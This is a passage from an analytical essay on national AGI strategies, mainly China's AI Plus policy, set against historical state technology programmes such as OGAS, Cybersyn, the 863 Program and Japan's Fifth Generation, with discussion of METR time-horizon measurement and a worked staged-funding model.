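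There are also signs of the first kind of policy. The Five-Year Plan provides for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of Shanghai's World AI Conference by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), Triolo writes that the government is working with chip companies to allocate the output of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Johnson's reading would become much stronger if officials built one of these clusters and reserved it for one laboratory. But Triolo expects the first users of Huawei's newest system, which links 8,192 chips, to be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telecoms operators and other organisations that need entirely Chinese equipment.

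Alvin Wang Graylin reports that China's leading private laboratories still train their best models largely on American chips, which they reach through partners abroad, because Huawei's chips are about two generations behind. A government that had staked the country's future on AGI would be unlikely to choose this arrangement, but China's may have no alternative until Chinese chips improve. The evidence therefore does not yet show whether the government is unwilling or unable to concentrate its computing power.

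### AGI that learns through robots

Chinese companies and scientists talk about AGI more freely than officials do. Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Silicon Valley companies describe a similar goal, but Wu has a different account of how AI will reach it. According to Qian, he argues that an AI cannot keep improving on stored data, which contains only what people already know, and that it has to act in the physical world and learn from the results.

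The leading American laboratories mostly expect AI to improve itself by automating AI research. Zhang Peng, who runs the Beijing company Z.ai, describes a loop in which AI learns by acting in the physical world. Developers first build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, then give it hands and feet. The brain predicts the results of its actions and learns from what actually happens.

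A warehouse robot, for example, might pick up a wet cardboard box. Its model predicts that the box will stay in its grip, but the box slips. The error changes the model, and the robot grips the next wet box more firmly. This is feedback in Wiener's sense, applied to the model itself. It is also slow. A hundred robots that each tried a grip every ten seconds would make 864,000 attempts in a day, and more chips would not speed them up as they would a program testing its own code.

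Some of China's most respected scientists favour this approach. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, thinks AI needs robots to understand the physical world, although he expects large models to remain the foundation. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered the field in China in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first from talking to people, then from acting on computers, and finally from acting in the world. There is no single Chinese theory, however. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has bet on mathematics and coding, language, and models that also handle images and sound, and has shown little interest in robots.

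The theory that AGI will come from robots suits China's circumstances. American chip controls are a crippling handicap if AGI comes from writing code on enormous numbers of chips, but China's manufacturing base, the world's largest, is an advantage if it comes from robots. Qian calls this a potential leapfrog, though she thinks that scientists' sincere beliefs shaped the theory along with the constraints. She suspects that American companies' focus on code and chips also reflects their resources, since they have plenty of chips and fewer factories.

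Graylin's report from Shanghai casts doubt on the advantage. He writes that China is strong at building robots, but that the difficult part is the software that controls them, and training it takes chips China lacks. A strategy built on robots may therefore still be limited by the chip shortage it was supposed to avoid. Unitree, a leading robot maker, produced 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025 and still did about 80 per cent of its assembly by hand.

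Chinese laboratories also do much of what American laboratories do, without the label. In February 2026 the Shanghai company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system had found more than a hundred new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, and the institute presented its work as a contribution to AI Plus. Qian concludes that analysts who search speeches and plans for the word AGI will misjudge what China is building. This makes the documents weaker evidence for both of the other readings.

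### New models and official statements in 2026

The dispute reopened when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 shortly before the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, calls it the largest model that anyone can download. A second article in *The Wire China* said the releases shocked people who had taken Beijing's interest in applications as a sign that it was "not AGI-pilled".

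The models show that private Chinese companies are working near the frontier, but not what the government wants. Moonshot's decision to give Kimi K3 away is also evidence against a race, since a state that believed the first AGI would dominate the world would want to keep its best models at home. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, but laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing. Such limits would still be weak evidence of a race, since Washington's June order against Anthropic seems to have had other causes.

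DeepSeek provides the best recent evidence for Johnson's reading. In 2025 Loke said that the government was not putting key resources behind handpicked AGI champions. By July 2026 DeepSeek was partly state-owned, according to Graylin, and investors valued it partly because they expected the state to support it. Its founder has said that he wants to build AGI. But central and local governments are seeking shares in many AI start-ups, so the state's stake in DeepSeek may reflect a general policy of owning successful companies.

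People at the laboratories Graylin visited defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one long-term goal among several. This definition is close to some American ones, but it leaves out the sudden takeoff and lasting dominance that Americans often attach to the term.

Xi opened the conference with a speech on openness, safety and sharing the benefits of AI. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) highlights his measures to help developing countries, including 5,000 training places over five years. A day earlier, 29 countries had signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In the December statement on penetration rates, a planning commission official named mining, work at heights and emergency response as priorities for AI Plus up to 2030.

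### How much of Zhao's method survives

Zhao Ziyang kept the urgency of Toffler's book and dropped its theory of history. China's current leaders have been similarly selective with Silicon Valley's story about AI. They accept that AI will transform production and that falling behind would be dangerous, but their publications leave out the claims that AGI is only a few years away and that the first country to build it will dominate the others. Their language is still competitive. In 2017 the planners already wanted a "first-mover advantage", and in 2025 Xi wanted superiority.

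Zhao's policy followed his reading, however, whereas China's emphasis on applications predates its leaders' interest in AGI. *American Affairs* traces that emphasis to the Internet Plus plan of 2015, two years before the first national AI plan and seven before ChatGPT. Beijing would almost certainly have produced AI Plus, with similar targets, without the American story about AGI. The half-sentence of 2026 is the part most likely to depend on that story, though Chinese scientists also had their own ideas about machine intelligence.

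The closer resemblance is to the four scientists of 1986, who opened their proposal with Zhao's New Technological Revolution when they asked Deng Xiaoping for money. Qian describes laboratories and universities doing the same with AI Plus, explaining how AGI would help manufacturing or the management of public data. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, is a direct link to the earlier programme, as he had been a chief scientist for information technology in the 863 Program. Qian sees the lecture as a channel through which believers in AGI reached the leadership, since Zheng thinks AGI will come from machines that perceive and act in the physical world. The anonymous ChinaTalk writer cautions that the Party picks lecturers who will tell Xi what he already expects to hear.

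The comparison with Zhao is an inference from published texts. Nobody outside the Party has seen the drafts of the Five-Year Plan, and no public document shows that its drafters had Zhao's example in mind. Any government that wanted a foreign technology without foreign politics might have behaved similarly. But his case shows that scientists can use an official phrase that carries no budget to argue for funding.

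## Where the past programmes went wrong and how AI differs

The four scientists who wrote to Deng Xiaoping in 1986 got a national programme within months. Viktor Glushkov spent eight years asking the Soviet government for a computer network but got only a department and some computing centres. Each request drew on a foreign idea that the country's leaders had already endorsed. The table compares these two cases with the other six.

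| Case | Who carried the story, and their interest | The state's problem | What the state funded or did | Outcome | Did the story prove right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet cybernetics and OGAS | Kitov, Berg and Glushkov, who wanted computers, institutes and posts | Planning an economy from late and false figures | Institutes, computing centres, factory systems | Ministries blocked the national network | Nobody tested it |
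| American alarm over Soviet cybernetics | Ford and other CIA analysts, whose job was to study the threat | Fear of another Sputnik | A panel and more intelligence reports | No large programme | No |
| Project Cybersyn | Beer, who earned a fee and a chance to try his theory, and Flores | Running newly nationalised firms | Telex network, software, operations room | Officials used the telex; the coup ended the rest | Only in small part |
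| Toffler in China | Toffler, who sold books and lectures, and engineers rising into office | Poverty and a missed industrial revolution | The 863 Program, 10 billion yuan at first | Thirty years of research, competitive grants, human spaceflight | Right about computers and genetics, wrong about the route to growth |
| Fifth Generation project | MITI's planners, and Feigenbaum abroad | A computer industry that had caught up and needed a new aim | About $417 million in Japan, about $3 billion in Western responses | ICOT met most engineering targets but found few users | Yes, decades later and by another method |
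| The AGI race in the United States | AI companies, essayists and former officials | Rivalry with China | Chip controls, military AI, looser regulation | Unfinished | Largely right so far about speed; no proof of lasting dominance or of a Chinese race |
| The European Commission's forecast | Three chief executives and one scientist | A rigid budget and dependence on foreign suppliers | AI Factories and a gigafactory plan | Unfinished | Yes, about reasoning |
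| AGI in Chinese planning | Chinese founders and scientists who wanted funding | A shrinking workforce and a shortage of chips | AI Plus, computing vouchers, an investment fund | Unfinished | Too early to tell |

Several of these stories were right about the direction of technology but wrong about the date or the method, and a government can waste money by acting on such a story. Machines now converse, recognise speech and translate, as Japan's planners promised, but engineers built them by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, not by storing rules. Simon and Newell's 1958 chess prediction came true about thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

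### Five possible causes of failure

No single cause explains every failure. The programmes' dependence on organisations that stood to lose power explains the most, and the financial interests of those promoting the narratives explain the least.

Japan suffered the most from betting on one technical design, since most of ICOT's software needed ICOT's machines. The 863 Program covered seven fields, so a disappointment in one could not ruin the whole programme. But single designs also succeed, as China's astronaut capsule did. Its engineers knew a capsule could work because the Americans and Soviets had flown them, whereas nobody had built what ICOT promised. Spreading the money isn't enough either, since DARPA funded three military applications and did not get machine intelligence from any of them. OGAS was never built, for reasons other than its design, and the American panel of 1963 funded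 no design. Cybersyn depended on one theory of organisation, but its most useful part, the telex network, hardly needed the theory. Of today's three governments, the Commission comes closest to a single bet with its gigafactories. The Chinese State Council has asked for research along several paths, and Washington mostly leaves the choice to companies.

OGAS is the clearest example of a programme that depended on organisations it threatened. The government gave the project to the Central Statistical Administration, whose main function OGAS would have taken away. Cybersyn needed daily figures from managers who gained little by sending them. The 863 Program did well while it bypassed the ministries and worse after officials took back control. Japan's ICOT project threatened nobody, but it failed commercially because the manufacturers did not want to sell its machines. The dependence that hurt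 OGAS appears today wherever a government needs the consent of the companies it wants to restrain. Trump's order of June 2026 lets companies refuse early access to their models, and von der Leyen's proposal to pace frontier development needs the agreement of firms that would lose by it. In AI Plus, the officials who report adoption have reason to make it look high.

A single patron matters less than Cybersyn's end suggests. That project did end with Allende, and one factory dropped it when its manager left. But Kosygin was still premier when the Politburo cut Glushkov's system down, and the 863 Program outlasted Zhao's disgrace. The Fifth Generation had a ministry and eight companies behind it and ran its full term. The American panel lost its president and its science adviser, but it had already found nothing worth funding. A programme's survival seems to depend on whether the next person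 in office has a use for it. Zhao's successors could take credit for the 863 Program, and Trump's officials kept using Biden's AI Safety Institute under another name. They had no use at the time for Biden's testing order, which lasted only until the day he left office. Von der Leyen's gigafactories and Xi's AI Plus have not yet faced a change of leader.

Governments that mistook a rival's plan for an existing capability made bad judgments, but they did not always end up with bad programmes. The CIA's analysts reported a Soviet network that existed only in proposals, and the White House panel caught the mistake before it had much effect. Western governments misjudged ICOT, yet some of the computing research they funded in response was useful. Reagan's missile defence was also only a plan in 1986, when the Chinese scientists cited it to Deng. Glushkov's case was different because ARPANET already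 existed when it revived Soviet interest in a network, but the Politburo still rejected his version. In Chile, journalists mistook their own government's plans for a working system, which damaged Cybersyn's reputation. The pattern does not cover the Commission's forecast, which did not concern a rival. American claims that China is racing to AGI may be another misreading of a rival, and Triolo suspects that Chinese leaders are reading American intentions in much the same way.

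Nearly every story in the table came from someone who stood to gain from it, including the stories that proved right. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on researchers who had promised DARPA too much and felt they could not promise less in their next proposal, "so they promised more". Feigenbaum exaggerated the Japanese threat while seeking funding for his own field. But Huang and Altman also gained from the forecast that von der Leyen repeated, and it came true. The officials who had assumed 2050 had nothing to gain and were wrong. A sales motive is a reason to look for other evidence, but it cannot explain why some programmes worked and others failed, because it was present in both.

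### Adapting the story to domestic goals

Adaptation does not distinguish the successful programmes from the failed ones, because politicians rarely adopt a foreign story without adapting it. Zhao kept the parts of *The Third Wave* that suited China, and the programme that followed did better than most. But the Soviet mathematicians who rehabilitated cybernetics changed Wiener's theory much more than Zhao changed Toffler's, and OGAS still failed. Allende insisted on a decentralised and participatory version of Beer's ideas, MITI gave French and British logic programming a Japanese purpose, and Trump's officials turned a race to build AGI into a race to sell American equipment.

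Zhao's adaptation probably did help in a narrower way. The 863 Program aimed only to keep pace with richer countries, so it could succeed even if Toffler was wrong about skipping industry. AI Plus has the same advantage, because a factory that uses AI to find faulty parts benefits whether or not AGI arrives. By contrast, OGAS needed honest figures from every factory before it could do what Glushkov had promised. A large data centre designed to train frontier models also depends heavily on one forecast, though its owners can rent out the processors if the forecast fails.

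### Few cases and famous ones

These judgments rest on very little evidence. Five causes, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and there are only eight cases. Three are unfinished and one had no programme, which leaves four, too few to tell which cause did the damage when several were present.

Historians also remember the cases that make good stories. If, hypothetically, twenty governments built programmes on imported futurist narratives, four failed strikingly, and historians wrote about only those four and one of the sixteen successes, readers would put the failure rate at 80 per cent when it was 20. MITI's earlier projects helped Japanese companies to catch up, but they have no legend like Cybersyn's. Leaving out such successes makes imported narratives look more dangerous than they may be.

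The cases are also not independent, since Soviet plans caused the American alarm and news of ARPANET reopened the Soviet debate. Nobody has observed a China without Toffler or a DARPA without the Japanese announcement, so any claim about what would have happened without them is an estimate.

### Measuring what AI can do

Kennedy's advisers had no way to test a Soviet planning computer. Officials can now test an AI model by giving it work and seeing how it does. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, on which *AI 2027* based its timeline. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on METR's site, defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time.

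METR times software engineers on a set of tasks, has each model try the same tasks repeatedly, and fits a curve to the results. In its original form the curve is

log-odds of success = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

where *t* is the human time, *α* reflects the model's ability and *β* shows how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the *t* at which the right-hand side is zero. Take invented values of 3 for *α* and 0.6 for *β*, with *t* in minutes. The 50 per cent horizon is then 2⁵, or 32 minutes. Success four times in five needs odds of four to one, which brings the horizon down to about six and a half minutes. The same model can sound capable or feeble depending on the reliability a user needs.

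The results have improved very fast. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

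The trend is more trustworthy than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested. The uncertainty is widest for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for one model released early in 2026, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range spans more than a year of progress.

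Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a subtler problem in METR's earlier data. METR had no usable human timing for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. They also found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than progressing from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

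METR can time only tasks whose success it can check. For its November update, it also tested models on work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

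Company records suggest a similar gap. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's best figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80 per cent success and finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. His ratios are rough because they depend on converting another index into METR's units. The tasks also differ, since a researcher's request may be vague or impossible, while METR's tasks come with full instructions. But most office work is closer to the researcher's request, and a ministry that expected its AI system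 to handle 27-hour tasks would be disappointed. OpenAI's figure had, however, doubled since March.

Another widely used measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, an index point, unlike a time horizon, does not correspond to anything outside the scale. Nobody can say which additional jobs a model can do when its score rises from 160 to 174.

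Models also differ in ways a single number doesn't show. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an earlier OpenAI model led the index overall but trailed Anthropic's on software. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own office. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, and the two models that tied on the index finished 17 points apart. Epoch AI has also found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train on the results.

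Measurement is most useful for avoiding the old mistake of treating a rival's plans as capabilities. The CIA had to rely mainly on Soviet publications, but anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it. Measurement helps a government less when it wants AI to improve care for the elderly or draft sound policy, because that work is the hardest to check. A minister who sees only a chart of rising AI performance could easily expect too much from AI in hospitals and too little in computer security.

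### Private money and narrators who build

Unlike Glushkov, Beer and ICOT, AI companies mostly do not need a government's money. The $650 billion that four American companies announced for 2026 is several hundred times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation in ten years, even after inflation. No statistics office can delay the technology by reworking the plans for two years, and if the investment fails, shareholders will bear most of the loss. Private funding weakens the case for a large state programme, because AI will probably arrive without one. It also weakens the state, as Europeans learned in June 2026, when they found they could lose access to a technology they had neither paid for nor controlled. Private investors have also bet on similar training methods and very large sites, so a government that copies them does not spread its risk.

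Today's AI narrators are new in having paying customers and in holding evidence nobody else can see. It is less new that they build the technology they describe. Toffler and Feigenbaum did not build the machines they warned about, but Glushkov and Beer built theirs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, gives its main conclusions but discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other AI developers.

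Outsiders have to infer the rest. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to work out how much Anthropic's researchers had sped up, given METR's central estimate that the pace of progress had doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the removed evidence. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up, which raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

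The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If labour counted for a third and experiments for two thirds, the speed-up would have to be between 8 and 27 times (2³ to 3³). Anthropic could probably narrow that range from its own records, but a government reading the public report cannot.

The builders therefore deserve more weight than Toffler did, because they know more. Their claims also need closer checking, because the builders can choose what others see. Cotra notes that Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company can face legal claims over a false statement in such a filing, so the filing is better evidence than an interview.

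### Forecasts of one to three years

In 1962 Schlesinger warned about what could happen by 1970, Japan's planners promised results in ten years, and Toffler gave no date that anyone could check. Today's forecasts mostly look one to three years ahead, so they can be checked sooner. AI 2027's forecasters have publicly revised their dates several times, and von der Leyen was still in office when the date in her forecast arrived.

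Even a forecast of less than a year is hard to score when the measure changes. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best AI time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By 5 March a model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. In November METR reported up to 27 hours, within her original range. But METR had changed its tasks by then, so this result does not show that the January forecast was right.

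Near-term forecasts limit the damage a false story can do. A minister who funds a programme because AGI is expected by 2028 will learn whether the forecast was right before many of the contracts are signed. But if it is right, the minister has less time to prepare than it takes to build a power station.

### Britain's plan and Cybersyn

Commentators already use the old cases to judge new policies. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, led by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford and published in January 2025, called for AI Growth Zones, more computing capacity and a new unit called UK Sovereign AI. Within days, the computational scientist and consultant von Csefalvay (2025) compared it with Cybersyn in *Deja Vu, All Over Again*. He argued that OGAS, Cybersyn and the Fifth Generation had "all failed spectacularly despite massive government backing", and that governments should remove obstacles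 and get out of the way.

The history does not support the claim about backing. The Soviet government never gave OGAS the money Glushkov asked for, and Flores called Cybersyn's cost very small. The Fifth Generation had substantial funding and met most of its engineering targets. Von Csefalvay concedes in a footnote that the coup came before Cybersyn could fail completely. An article in Farsight (2021), a magazine about the future, starts from the same interruption and speculates about what a democratic socialist web might have become. Because the coup ended Cybersyn early, there is no evidence for either outcome.

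Cybersyn was meant to help the state manage factories it owned, while the British plan would help private companies get computers and sites. Von Csefalvay does not mention the closer precedent, Alvey, which was Britain's own response to the Fifth Generation. His doubts about officials picking winners apply to UK Sovereign AI, and his complaint that Britain was late to buy computing power is fair. But that complaint is about too little government action, so the Cybersyn comparison cannot support it.

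### One large bet or staged funding

In 2019 the OECD's *Government and Artificial Intelligence* advised governments to keep revising their AI strategies as the technology changed and to hold a portfolio of projects. That advice is sound if governments lose little by waiting. The example below uses invented numbers to test the advice.

A hypothetical ministry thinks AGI is 50 per cent likely to arrive within three years. It can commit 10 billion now to one national computing centre, including staff and security. If AGI arrives, being ready is worth 30 billion to the country, including harms avoided, for a net gain of 20 billion. If AGI does not arrive, the centre is worth only 3 billion for other uses, for a net loss of 7 billion. The average net gain from this large bet is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 7, or 6.5 billion.

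The ministry could instead spend 2 billion now on a site, a power connection and a small staff, and decide on the other 8 billion after eighteen months. If AGI does not look likely by then, the ministry stops and loses 1 billion. If AGI does look likely, the ministry finishes the centre a year late, which costs it *L* billion. If the ministry always reads the evidence correctly, staged funding is worth 0.5 × (20 − *L*) − 0.5 × 1, or 9.5 − 0.5*L* billion. The two choices are worth the same when *L* is 6, and staged funding is better when *L* is lower.

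Changing one assumption at a time moves that break-even point a long way.

| Assumption | Cost of lateness above which the large bet wins |
|---|---|
| As above | 6 billion |
| AGI is 70 per cent likely | about 2.6 billion |
| AGI is 30 per cent likely | 14 billion |
| The ministry misreads the evidence one time in five | 0.75 billion |
| The large bet has a 30 per cent chance of being the wrong design, and waiting reveals the right one | about 14 billion |
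| The ministry never stops a project it has started | any cost at all |

Misreading the evidence does more damage than a fairly large change in the odds of AGI. A ministry that misreads it one time in five will sometimes abandon a centre just before it needs it, and sometimes finish one it does not need. Better measurement would therefore help a government that funds in stages a good deal. METR's time horizons are useful, but they measure little of the judgment that AGI would also require.

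Officials are most likely to forget the row about stopping. Staged funding saves money only if somebody closes the project when the evidence is poor. Otherwise it just delays the project. Past investment creates pressure for returns, as Oldenburg and Papyshev note, and the 863 Program ran for thirty years despite complaints about its results.

The cost of being late is the hardest number to estimate. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of a couple of years could be decisive implies that a late country loses nearly all of the 30 billion. That would easily justify the large bet for a country that could come first, but most could not. For the others, being late means a year without a domestic centre while foreign companies sell access to their models, which might cost only a billion or two. The American restrictions of June 2026 suggest a higher figure because access can end overnight, although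 in that case it was restored after eighteen days. With these numbers, a ministry should build now if it expects to lose access for a whole year and puts the damage above 6 billion.
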